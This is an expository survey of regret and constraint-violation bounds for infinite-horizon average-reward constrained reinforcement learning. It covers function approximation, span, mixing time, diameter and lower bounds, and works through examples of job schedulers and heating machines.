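# Regret and Constraint Violation in Infinite-Horizon Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation

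## Constrained learning in one unbroken run: the problem and its measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn numerical reward in an environment whose workings it does not know. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep a second quantity, such as energy use or risk, within a limit. Researchers measure the total reward the agent misses while it learns and the total amount by which it breaks the limit.

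Scheduling jobs on a server is a typical case of constrained learning in one unbroken run. In the version that Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) describe in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, the scheduler assigns jobs to machines that can each process only one job at a time. It tries to finish jobs quickly, and it has to keep the average queue length below a threshold. The task has no natural end, because jobs keep arriving and a backlog created by a poor decision remains until later decisions clear it. In a video game, by contrast, a player who loses goes back to the opening screen. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, use games to illustrate the episodic setup, in which the environment restores its initial state after a certain number of interactions. An operator could divide the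 scheduling task into "episodes" of a thousand decisions, but the queues would not empty at the end of each one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also has a reward $r(s,a)$ and a utility $g(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1, and a threshold $b$ for the utility. The agent does not know $P$ and observes only the states, rewards and utilities along its own path.

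Suppose the scheduler manages ten machines, each with room for 100 waiting jobs, and the limit is an average of 25 waiting jobs per machine. Setting $g = 1 - (\text{mean queue length})/100$ turns this limit into the requirement that utility average at least $b = 0.75$. A cost with an upper limit can be rewritten this way as a utility with a lower limit, and vice versa. There are about $10^{20}$ possible combinations of queue lengths, far too many for an agent to visit or list.

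A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if these probabilities do not change over time. Its gain is the long-run average reward per step,

$$J_r^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big],$$

and the same formula with $g$ in place of $r$ gives the utility gain $J_g^\pi$. The agent's problem is then

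$$\max_\pi\; J_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g^\pi \ge b .$$

The constraint can make the best stationary policy a random one. Suppose a machine has a single state and two settings. The fast setting earns reward 1 and utility 0, the gentle setting earns reward 0 and utility 1, and $b=0.5$. Always choosing the fast setting breaks the constraint, while always choosing the gentle one earns no reward. The best stationary policy chooses each setting with probability 0.5 at every step and has a reward gain of 0.5. An optimal agent can always take the action with the highest value when there is no constraint, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that this greedy policy may be infeasible when there is one. This causes many of the difficulties in the theory.

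### Gain, bias and span in a two-state chain

The gain describes the long run and ignores where a run begins. The bias function $v(s)$ records what the gain leaves out, namely the lasting advantage of starting in state $s$. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, write it as a sum of deviations from the gain:

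$$v^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t)-J^\pi\mid s_1=s\big].$$

(When the states visited cycle periodically, the sum has no ordinary limit, so an averaged limit takes its place.) The span $\mathrm{sp}(v)=\max_s v(s)-\min_s v(s)$ is the gap in $v$ between the best and worst starting states.

For example, a machine under a fixed policy is either cool or hot. At each step, a cool machine turns hot with probability 0.1, and a hot one cools with probability 0.4. The machine earns reward 1 when cool and 0 when hot. In the long run, it enters and leaves the cool state equally often, so the fraction of time it spends cool, $\mu$, satisfies $0.1\mu = 0.4(1-\mu)$. This gives $\mu = 0.8$, and the gain is also 0.8.

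A cool start gives expected rewards of $1, 0.9, 0.85, \ldots$, which exceed the gain by $0.2, 0.1, 0.05, \ldots$. These excesses sum to 0.4, so $v(\text{cool})=0.4$. A hot start gives expected rewards of $0, 0.4, 0.6, \ldots$, which fall short of the gain by $0.8, 0.4, 0.2, \ldots$. These shortfalls sum to 1.6, so $v(\text{hot})=-1.6$. The span is 2. Over 100 steps, the expected total reward is about 80.4 from a cool start and about 78.4 from a hot start, and the difference stays at 2 however long the machine runs.

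Gain and bias satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy reads

$$J^\pi+v^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The gain plus the standing of the present state equals one step's reward plus the expected standing of the next state. For the cool state, the left side is $0.8+0.4=1.2$ and the right side is $1+0.9(0.4)+0.1(-1.6)=1.2$. The equation fixes only the differences in $v$ between states, because adding the same constant to every $v(s)$ leaves it true. The span does not depend on that constant.

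If the machine is slower, with the two probabilities at 0.01 and 0.04, the gain is still 0.8, but the span rises to 20 because a hot machine now stays hot for 25 steps on average. A step into the wrong state therefore loses ten times as much reward as before. Hong and Tewari (2025) explain in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* that problems with a large span are harder to learn because the loss from entering a suboptimal state scales with the span.

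Learning algorithms usually work with the state-action version $q(s,a)$, which measures the relative advantage of starting in $s$ with action $a$. In an unconstrained problem, the optimal bias satisfies $v^*(s)=\max_a q^*(s,a)$. Ghosh and colleagues replace the maximum with the average $\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\,q^*(s,a)$ under the optimal feasible policy, once for the reward and once for the utility. They also assume that neither the reward gain nor the utility gain of that policy depends on the starting state.

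### Regret and violation along a single trajectory

Let $J_r^*$ be the highest reward gain that any stationary policy can reach while meeting the constraint. After $T$ steps the two standard measures are

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big(J_r^*-r(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big(b-g(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Both measures use the rewards and utilities that the agent actually collected on its one path, including the effects of poor early steps and bad luck. Luck alone has a considerable effect. In the cool/hot chain, where there is nothing to learn, a million steps yield a total reward of 800,000, give or take about 700, and that spread grows like $\sqrt T$.

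The violation is a signed sum, so surpluses offset shortfalls. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this "soft violation" and describes it as the standard notion for budgets and long-run averages.

Regret and constraint violation mean little separately. Regret can be negative, because an agent that ignores the constraint may collect more reward than the best policy that respects it. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, observed this in a 32,000-step simulation, repeated ten times, on a small CMDP where the early actions with the highest rewards work against the constraint. One earlier algorithm ended with negative regret, while its violation grew in proportion to time.

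Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $T$, and an agent that learns nothing may lose a fixed amount at every step forever. Theorists therefore look for sublinear bounds, of the form $C\,T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$. The ratio $\mathrm{Regret}(T)/T$ equals the optimal gain minus the agent's average reward so far, so under such a bound this gap is at most $C\,T^{\alpha-1}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Likewise, a sublinear bound on the violation means that average utility falls short of $b$ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. These bounds concern averages over the whole run, so the agent can still have bad stretches late in the run if they are rare enough.

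How fast the average shortfall vanishes depends on the exponent. The table takes $C=1$.

| Growth of the bound | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Average per step | Steps until the average falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 thousand |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 0.010 | 1 million |
| $T^{3/4}$ | 31,623 | 0.032 | 100 million |
| $T^{4/5}$ | 63,096 | 0.063 | 10 billion |

If the scheduler's violation is 1,000 after a million decisions, its average queue is 0.1 jobs per machine over the limit of 25. A violation of 63,096 puts the average 6.3 jobs over, about a quarter of the limit.

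All four exponents occur in the literature on average-reward CMDPs, for both regret and violation. For problems with linear structure, Ghosh and colleagues proved $T^{1/2}$ for an algorithm that nobody knows how to run efficiently and $T^{3/4}$ for an efficient one. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) improved the efficient rate to $T^{2/3}$. Bai and colleagues obtained $T^{4/5}$ for policies as general as neural networks. In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee reached $T^{1/2}$ efficiently with a state-augmentation method, but only for tabular problems, which have few enough states to list. They leave the linear case open. These rates rest on different assumptions about how states connect, so they can't simply be ranked. No method can improve on $T^{1/2}$ regret in general, because a lower bound of that order holds even for tabular problems without a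 constraint.

Comparing bounds by their exponent of $T$ also ignores other factors. Papers write $\tilde O(\cdot)$ to drop logarithmic factors, and the headline rates often omit the span and the number of features $d$. The two linear bounds of Ghosh and colleagues are of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ and $(dT)^{3/4}$. With $d=100$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, both expressions equal the trivial bound $T$. Each drops below $T$ only once $T$ exceeds $d^3$, and including the span and logarithmic factors raises that threshold further.

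Some bounds hold with high probability, meaning that they cover the realized path in all but a small fraction of runs. Others hold in expectation and cover only the mean over many runs. High-probability bounds are therefore more informative for a system that runs once.

### Discounting, and how far it departs from the average

Much of reinforcement learning uses a different long-run criterion, which weights a reward $t-1$ steps ahead by $\gamma^{t-1}$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

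$$V_\gamma^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^\infty\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big].$$

The weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^\pi(s)$ is a weighted average of the rewards, with more weight on earlier ones. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights become more equal and the average approaches the gain.

The Bellman equation shows how closely. It implies that the expected reward at step $t$ equals $J+\mathbb E[v(s_t)]-\mathbb E[v(s_{t+1})]$. Multiply by $\gamma^{t-1}$, add over all $t$, and collect the terms that belong to the same state:

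$$V_\gamma^\pi(s)=\frac{J^\pi}{1-\gamma}+v^\pi(s)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-2}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[v^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-2}$ sum to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of bias values. A single bias value and an average of bias values can differ by at most the span. Multiplying through by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^\pi(s)-J^\pi\big|\le(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(v^\pi).$$

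In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019) prove the same inequality for the optimal values of an unconstrained problem. They also show that the span of the optimal discounted value is at most twice $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$, even though the value grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The cool/hot chain has a gain of 0.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the normalized discounted value is 0.836 from cool and 0.655 from hot, and the permitted gap is 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values are 0.804 and 0.784, and the permitted gap is 0.02.

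The inequality lets an algorithm solve a discounted problem, for which better tools exist, instead of the average-reward one. In the 2019 analysis of Wei and colleagues, the discounting error adds up to about $T(1-\gamma)$ over the run, while the regret from learning grows like $\sqrt{T/(1-\gamma)}$. Choosing $\gamma$ to balance these two terms gives their $T^{2/3}$ regret. At a million steps, the terms balance at $\gamma=0.99$, where each is about 10,000.

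The substitution is riskier for constraints. The inequality holds for the utility as well as the reward, so a policy that meets the average constraint meets the discounted one up to $(1-\gamma)$ times the span of the utility's bias. But a policy that meets the discounted constraint can violate the average one, as Yu, Bae and Lee note. Suppose the machine has to be cool at least 82 percent of the time. From a cool start with $\gamma=0.9$, its discounted score of 0.836 passes, yet in the long run the machine is cool only 80 percent of the time. The whole difference comes from the favorable start, which benefits an agent that never restarts only once.

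### Large state spaces and the price of the constraint

An agent facing $10^{20}$ states has to generalize from those it has visited. In a linear CMDP, a known feature map $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ coordinates determines everything through inner products:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r,\qquad g(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_g .$$

The agent does not know $\mu$. The assumption makes the expected bias of the next state linear in $\phi$, so the agent can learn the function $q$ by estimating $d$ weights by regression. The transition rule is no simpler than before, since $\mu$ can take a separate value at each of the possibly infinitely many states. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* that the weight vector for the optimal $q$ has length at most $(2+\mathrm{sp}(v^*))\sqrt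 d$, so the span also controls the size of the set of weights the agent has to search.

Tabular problems are the special case with one feature per state-action pair. In other problems, someone has to supply features for which the equations hold exactly, and Bai and colleagues call this unrealistic.

Their alternative, general parameterization, puts the structure into the policy. The agent chooses among policies $\pi_\theta$ indexed by a parameter vector $\theta\in\mathbb R^d$, with $d$ much smaller than the number of state-action pairs, and solves

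$$\max_\theta\; J_r^{\pi_\theta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g^{\pi_\theta}\ge b .$$

The parameters $\theta$ can be the weights of a neural network, which the agent improves by gradient steps without a model of the transitions. But the class $\{\pi_\theta\}$ may not contain the best policy. If the resulting approximation error is 0.01 per step, its contribution to the regret is 10,000 after a million steps and grows in proportion to $T$. The reported rate of $T^{4/5}$ omits this term. According to *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025), most work on general parameterization also assumes ergodicity, a strong condition on how states connect.

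Nearly all of these algorithms need some slack in the constraint. The Slater condition requires a policy $\bar\pi$ with

$$J_g^{\bar\pi}\ge b+\delta\quad\text{for some }\delta>0,$$

and its main use is to limit how high a price an algorithm must ever put on the constraint. For the scheduler, a policy that holds the queues to 15 jobs per machine has utility 0.85 and a Slater margin of $\delta=0.1$. Algorithms commonly take $\delta$ as an input, though they do not need to know the policy that attains it.

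The price itself appears in the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r^\pi+\lambda\,(J_g^\pi-b),\qquad\lambda\ge0,$$

which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with reward $r+\lambda g$ for each fixed value of the dual variable $\lambda$. A primal-dual algorithm improves the policy for the current price, then raises $\lambda$ if utility falls short of $b$ and lowers it if there is a surplus. In the example of the fast and gentle settings, any price below 1 makes the fast setting optimal at every step and any price above 1 makes the gentle one optimal. At $\lambda=1$ the two tie, so the price alone does not single out the fair coin that solves the problem. An algorithm has to reach the right mixture by some further means, for example by smoothing its policies or by moving between the two settings as the price moves.

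### What a fixed episode length supplies

In a resettable problem with episodes of $H$ steps, the episode length bounds the values without any further assumption, because a total of $H$ rewards between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and $H$. The error in predicting the value of the next state scales with the range of possible values, so this bound determines how much data the agent needs. The episode length also simplifies planning, because nothing follows the last step, so its value is known and the algorithm can work backward from it. In the average-reward setting, as the 2019 paper by Wei and colleagues explains, backward induction is impossible because there is no last step, the contraction argument used to prove that discounted planning converges does not apply, and estimates of $q$ may grow without bound.

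Resets also prevent earlier mistakes from affecting where the next episode starts, so a bad decision adds at most $H$ to the regret. Sublinear regret is therefore always possible in the episodic setting. An unbroken run lacks this guarantee, and Hong and Tewari describe an agent that enters a bad state from which it cannot recover and then loses a constant amount at every remaining step. Sublinear regret requires the optimal gain to be the same from every starting state. Assuming this rules out such traps, but a real system may not satisfy the assumption.

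The analysis therefore needs another quantity in place of $H$. One option is the span of the optimal bias, which limits both the useful range of values and the reward that a detour can lose. Hong and Tewari, like many others, assume that the learner knows this span or an upper bound on it. If the learner knows only an upper bound, the regret scales with that bound. Another option is the time that the state distribution takes to settle under any policy.

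Agrawal and Agrawal (2024), in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, use a substitute that is closer to a reset. They assume that some state recurs within $H$ steps, in expectation or with constant probability, whatever policy the agent follows. This strictly generalizes the episodic assumption, since the starting state of an episodic problem recurs at every reset. For the scheduler, the recurring state might be all queues being empty, provided that they drain under even its worst policy. For unconstrained tabular problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove a regret bound of order $H^5S\sqrt{AT}$. This bound is smaller than $T$ only when $T$ exceeds $H^{10}S^2A$, which is at least ten billion steps when $H = 10$.

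## What the bounds assume about how states connect

The span, the settling time and the return time of a recurring state can each take the place of an episode length, but each is finite only if the states connect in a suitable way. Theorists sort decision processes into four nested classes, from narrowest to widest: ergodic, unichain, weakly communicating and multichain. Yu and colleagues, in their paper on weakly communicating problems, note that fewer proof techniques work for the wider classes. For example, it is harder to establish strong duality, which lets an algorithm replace the constraint with a penalty. The regret bounds for these classes are also usually weaker.

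### The four classes

A fixed stationary policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. If there are finitely many states, the chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and whose members it keeps revisiting. States outside the recurrent classes are transient, and the chain eventually leaves them for good. The gain is an average over the recurrent class where the chain ends up, so it can depend on the starting state only if the policy has more than one recurrent class.

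A process is ergodic if, under every stationary policy, all states form one recurrent class and the chain does not return to states on a fixed cycle, such as only at even steps. The cool/hot machine is ergodic if the probabilities of heating up and cooling down are strictly between 0 and 1 under every available action. In an ergodic process, the gain of every stationary policy does not depend on the starting state.

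The job scheduler is not ergodic. If it sends every job to machine 1, the other nine queues drain and stay empty, so all states with jobs in those queues are transient under this policy.

A process is unichain if every policy has exactly one recurrent class. There may also be transient states, and the recurrent class may be periodic. Suppose the cool/hot machine starts in a break-in state, which it leaves with probability 0.02 at each step and never enters again. This process is unichain but not ergodic. Each policy's gain is still the same from every starting state, because all starting states lead to the same recurrent class. Any process with the kind of recurring state that Agrawal and Agrawal assume is also unichain, because every recurrent class must contain that state.

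The next class drops the requirement on every policy. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) calls a process weakly communicating if its states can be split into two sets, one where every state is transient under every policy and one where the agent can travel between any two states under some policy. An example is a machine with two modes whose operator can stay in the current mode or switch at each step. It isn't unichain, because the policy of always staying has two recurrent classes, and that policy's gain depends on the starting mode. Without a constraint, though, some optimal policy has the same gain from both modes, since the operator can always switch to the better one.

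Multichain is the widest class and, as Yu and colleagues define it, includes every finite process. One example is a machine that earns 0.5 per step when run gently and 1 when run fast, but each fast step has a 0.01 probability of breaking it permanently, after which it earns nothing. The best possible gain is 0.5 from the working state and 0 from the broken one, so even an optimal policy's gain depends on the starting state. Because such traps rule out sublinear regret, Chen and colleagues describe the weakly communicating condition as necessary for learning, even without constraints.

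### A constrained problem with no optimal stationary policy

Adding a constraint can leave a weakly communicating process without an optimal policy. Yu and colleagues show this with the two-mode machine. Staying in mode 1 earns utility 1, staying in mode 2 earns reward 1, and switching earns neither. The constraint is that utility must average at least 0.5.

If an agent alternates between the modes and gradually lengthens its stays, it wastes a smaller and smaller fraction of its steps on switching, and its average reward approaches 0.5. A stationary policy has to switch at random with fixed probabilities. If it leaves mode 1 with probability 0.01, and mode 2 with a slightly higher probability that brings utility to exactly 0.5, its reward gain is 0.490. If the probability of leaving mode 1 is 0.001 instead, the gain is 0.499. A probability of 0 would eliminate the waste, but the agent would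 never leave its first mode, so stationary policies can approach a gain of 0.5 but not attain it.

The span of the reward bias also grows without bound as the gain approaches 0.5. It is about 49 for the policy with gain 0.490 and about 499 for the one with gain 0.499. A regret bound that contains the span of the optimal policy therefore has no meaning here.

Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to claim that every weakly communicating CMDP has an optimal policy with constant reward and utility gains. This example contradicts that claim. Yu and colleagues separately assume that such a policy exists.

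### Mixing time, and how it bounds the span

The mixing time measures how quickly a chain forgets its starting state. Let $P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)$ be the distribution of the state $t$ steps after a start in $s$, and $\mu_\pi$ the long-run distribution under policy $\pi$. Then

$$t_{\mathrm{mix}}=\max_\pi\,\min\Big\{t\ge1:\ \big\|P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)-\mu_\pi\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\tfrac14\ \text{ for all } s\Big\}.$$

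The total variation distance, marked TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states.

In the cool/hot chain, the long-run probability of being cool is 0.8. From a hot start, the probability of being cool is 0 at first, 0.4 after one step and 0.6 after two, so the distance from the long-run distribution is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. From a cool start, the distance starts at 0.2. The mixing time is therefore 2 steps. For the slower version of the machine, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04, it is 23 steps. Chen and colleagues add up the absolute differences in probability, which doubles the distance and makes the original chain's mixing time 3 steps.

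Fast mixing implies a small span. In a chain that mixes, the bias difference between two starting states is

$$v(s)-v(s')=\sum_{t=1}^\infty\Big(\mathbb E\big[r(s_t,a_t)\mid s_1=s\big]-\mathbb E\big[r(s_t,a_t)\mid s_1=s'\big]\Big).$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, each term is at most the total variation distance between the two state distributions at that step. After $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ steps, both distributions are within 1/4 of $\mu_\pi$ and so within 1/2 of each other. Every further block of $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ steps at least halves the distance again. This gives

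$$\mathrm{sp}(v^\pi)\le t_{\mathrm{mix}}\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\big)=2\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}.$$

The bound is 4 for the original chain, whose span is 2, and 46 for the slower one, whose span is 20. It holds for every policy and for both the reward and the utility, so mixing is a convenient assumption for constrained problems. But the bound applies only to the true transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues warn that the model an agent estimates from data may not be ergodic even when the real process is, so an algorithm that plans in the estimated model needs another way to control the span.

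Their ergodic algorithm also relies on a constant $t_{\mathrm{hit}}$, the largest value of $1/\mu_\pi(s)$ over all policies and states. For the cool/hot chain it is $1/0.2=5$. With $S$ states, the least visited one has a long-run probability of at most $1/S$, so $t_{\mathrm{hit}}$ is at least $S$. A regret bound that grows with this constant is therefore useless for a problem with $10^{20}$ states.

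### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ may be infinite even if every policy eventually settles down. Wei and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on linear features, therefore assume the speed of mixing directly. They require a constant $t_{\mathrm{mix}}\ge1$ such that, for every policy and any two distributions $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ over states,

$$\big\|\nu_1P_\pi-\nu_2P_\pi\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le e^{-1/t_{\mathrm{mix}}}\,\big\|\nu_1-\nu_2\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}} .$$

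The condition means that one step under any policy shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a fixed factor. For the cool/hot chain the factor is 0.5, which corresponds to $t_{\mathrm{mix}}=1/\ln2\approx1.44$. The terms in the sum for the bias difference then shrink at least as fast as $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\ldots$, so the span is at most 2, which is also its exact value. Wei and colleagues prove that under this condition every policy's gain does not depend on the starting state. They bound the span by $8\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ for rewards between −1 and 1, or $4\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ for rewards between 0 and 1.

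This contraction condition is stricter than a finite mixing time. If only a few jobs can arrive or leave in one step, a scheduler that starts with empty queues and one that starts with full queues cannot be in the same state after that step, so the distance between their distributions is still 1. The condition therefore fails for every value of $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, even if the starting queue lengths have little effect after a few hundred steps. A contraction over blocks of many steps would avoid this problem.

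For their other algorithms, Wei and colleagues make a much weaker assumption. They assume only that the Bellman optimality equation has a bounded solution with a single gain $J^*$ for all states. Every finite weakly communicating process satisfies this assumption, and it does not restrict the behavior of poorly chosen policies.

### A cycle that never mixes

Mixing is sufficient for a small span but not necessary. A machine that always alternates between a working step, which earns reward 1, and a resting step, which earns 0, has a gain of 0.5. Its starting state determines its state at every later time, so the distance from the long-run distribution stays at 1/2 forever and the mixing time is infinite.

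If the process starts with work, the running total of rewards minus the gain is $\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12,0,\ldots$, which averages to 1/4. If it starts with rest, the total is $-\tfrac12,0,-\tfrac12,0,\ldots$, which averages to −1/4. These averages are the bias values, so the span is only 1/2. They satisfy the Bellman equation in the working state, where $0.5+0.25=1-0.25$.

Mixing time measures how long the starting state noticeably affects where the agent will be, while span measures how much the starting state affects the reward the agent collects. If every state of the slow cool/hot machine earned the same reward, its span would be 0, but its mixing time would still be 23.

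### Hitting time and target time

For unichain problems, *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh and Aggarwal, 2026) replaces the mixing time with two expected travel times. The hitting time $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ is the expected number of steps the agent takes to enter the recurrent class from the worst starting state. It is 50 for the machine with the break-in state and 0 for any process without transient states. It is unrelated to the similarly named $t_{\mathrm{hit}}$ of Chen and colleagues.

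The target time concerns travel inside the recurrent class. Draw a state $x$ from the long-run distribution, and let $T_x$ be the number of steps until the agent first reaches it. From a state $s$ in the class, the target time is

$$C_{\mathrm{tar}}=\sum_x\mu_\pi(x)\,\mathbb E_s[T_x].$$

A cool machine takes 10 steps on average to turn hot, and a hot one takes 2.5 steps to cool. The target time is $0.8\times0+0.2\times10=2$ from cool and $0.8\times2.5+0.2\times0=2$ from hot. The target time is always the same from every state in the class. The work/rest cycle has a target time of 1/2, although it never mixes. For both constants, the regret analysis uses the largest value over all policies the agent can choose.

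The target time controls the span directly. Writing $r_\pi(x)$ for the expected reward in state $x$ under the policy, one solution of the Bellman equation is

$$v^\pi(s)=-\sum_x\mu_\pi(x)\,r_\pi(x)\,\mathbb E_s[T_x].$$

By this formula, a starting state has a high value if it is close to states that the policy visits often and that have high rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values inside the recurrent class lie between $-C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and 0, so their span is at most $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$. Including transient starting states adds at most $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ to the span.

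Satheesh and Aggarwal say their method needs no knowledge of mixing times. But it does need an upper bound on $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$, because the agent has to run each new policy long enough to leave the transient states before it uses the data.

### Diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a constant that does not depend on how every policy behaves. The diameter is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the agent uses the fastest policy for each trip:

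$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s\big].$$

The diameter $D$ is 10 for the cool/hot chain and 1 for the two-mode machine. If exploration takes the agent to a bad part of the process, the agent can return in at most $D$ steps on average.

In unconstrained problems, the diameter $D$ bounds the span of the optimal bias from above. Wu, Zhou and Gu (2021) give a short argument for this in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs*. An agent that starts in $s'$ can travel to $s$ in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step, and then continue optimally. Starting in $s$ can therefore be worth at most $D$ more reward than starting in $s'$.

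Chen and colleagues note that this reasoning fails under constraints. In the two-mode machine, for example, the diameter is 1, and so is the optimal span without a constraint. With the constraint, the agent must also earn utility in mode 1, so it cannot move to mode 2 whenever that would increase its reward. The nearly optimal policies then have spans of 49, 499 and higher.

Transient states also make the diameter infinite, because the agent can never return to them. Jaksch and colleagues report that a later algorithm, REGAL, handles such states by replacing the diameter with an upper bound on the span of the optimal bias, but the learner has to know that bound.

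### Lower bounds on regret

The $\sqrt T$ lower bound for tabular problems comes from Jaksch and colleagues, who also show how it depends on the diameter. For any algorithm, any numbers of states and actions $S,A\ge10$, any diameter $D\ge20\log_AS$ and any $T\ge DSA$, there is an unconstrained process on which

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]\ge0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

With $S=A=10$ and $D=100$, the expected loss over a million steps is at least 1,500.

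A simplified two-state process shows where the square root comes from. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. It leaves the good state with probability $p=1/D$ at each step. An ordinary action in the bad state brings it back with probability $p$, while one unknown action does so with probability $p+\Delta$. With $D=100$, $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\Delta=0.0001$, an ordinary action succeeds about 5,000 times in 500,000 attempts and the best one about 5,050 times. Chance moves either count by about 70, so the agent can hardly tell the actions apart. Yet the best action raises the gain from 0.5 to about 0.5025, which adds about 2,500 in reward over the run.

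The loss is greatest when $\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt{p/T}$, because a larger $\Delta$ would be easier to detect and a smaller one would matter less. The resulting loss is of order $\sqrt{DT}$. More states and actions give the agent more candidates to test, which multiplies the loss by $\sqrt{SA}$.

For large state spaces, Wu and colleagues study linear mixture processes, in which $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s'\mid s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a known feature vector that depends on the whole transition and $\theta$ contains $d$ unknown weights. This class overlaps with the linear CMDPs of the previous section, but neither contains the other. They prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least $d\sqrt{DT}/2025$ on some linear mixture process if $d\ge2$ and $T\ge16d^2D/2025$. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses a similar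 two-state process to derive a lower bound of the same form for transition probabilities that follow a logistic model.

Wu and colleagues give an algorithm whose upper bound matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors when $d\ge D$ and $T\ge D^2d^3$. With $d=D=100$, this requires at least ten billion steps. At a million steps, the lower bound is about 494 and the upper bound exceeds the trivial value of 1,000,000, so we can learn little from the theory about the actual loss.

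They also obtain a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(v^*)\,T}$ for processes that are linear in features of state and action. Wei and colleagues' best upper bound for this setting, proved in 2020, is of order $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)\sqrt{d^3T}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d\,\mathrm{sp}(v^*)}$. For 100 features and a span of 20, the factor is about 45.

All these lower bounds also apply to constrained learning, because a constraint with $b=0$ is always satisfied, but they cover only regret. Violation has no comparable lower bound, and for ergodic tabular problems Chen and colleagues achieve $\sqrt T$ regret with violation that does not grow with $T$.

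### What the learner has to know

Many algorithms take the constants as inputs, and the penalty for not knowing them varies. An unknown diameter is the easiest to handle. Wu and colleagues start from a small guess and double it whenever the planner computes values with a larger span, which at most roughly doubles the regret bound. Without a known bound on the span, REGAL's regret bound grows with the number of states as $S^{3/2}$ instead of $S$.

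Regret bounds can be worse when the mixing time is unknown. In that case, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues for uniformly mixing processes has regret of order $T^{1/2+\xi}$ plus a constant $C^{1/\xi}$, where the designer chooses $\xi>0$ and $C$ depends on the process. With $\xi=0.1$ and $C=10$, the constant is ten billion.

| Assumption | Constants in the bounds | What must hold for every policy | What the learner must know in advance |
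|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic, finitely many states | $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, $t_{\mathrm{hit}}$ | All states recur, without a fixed rhythm | Both constants (Chen and colleagues) |
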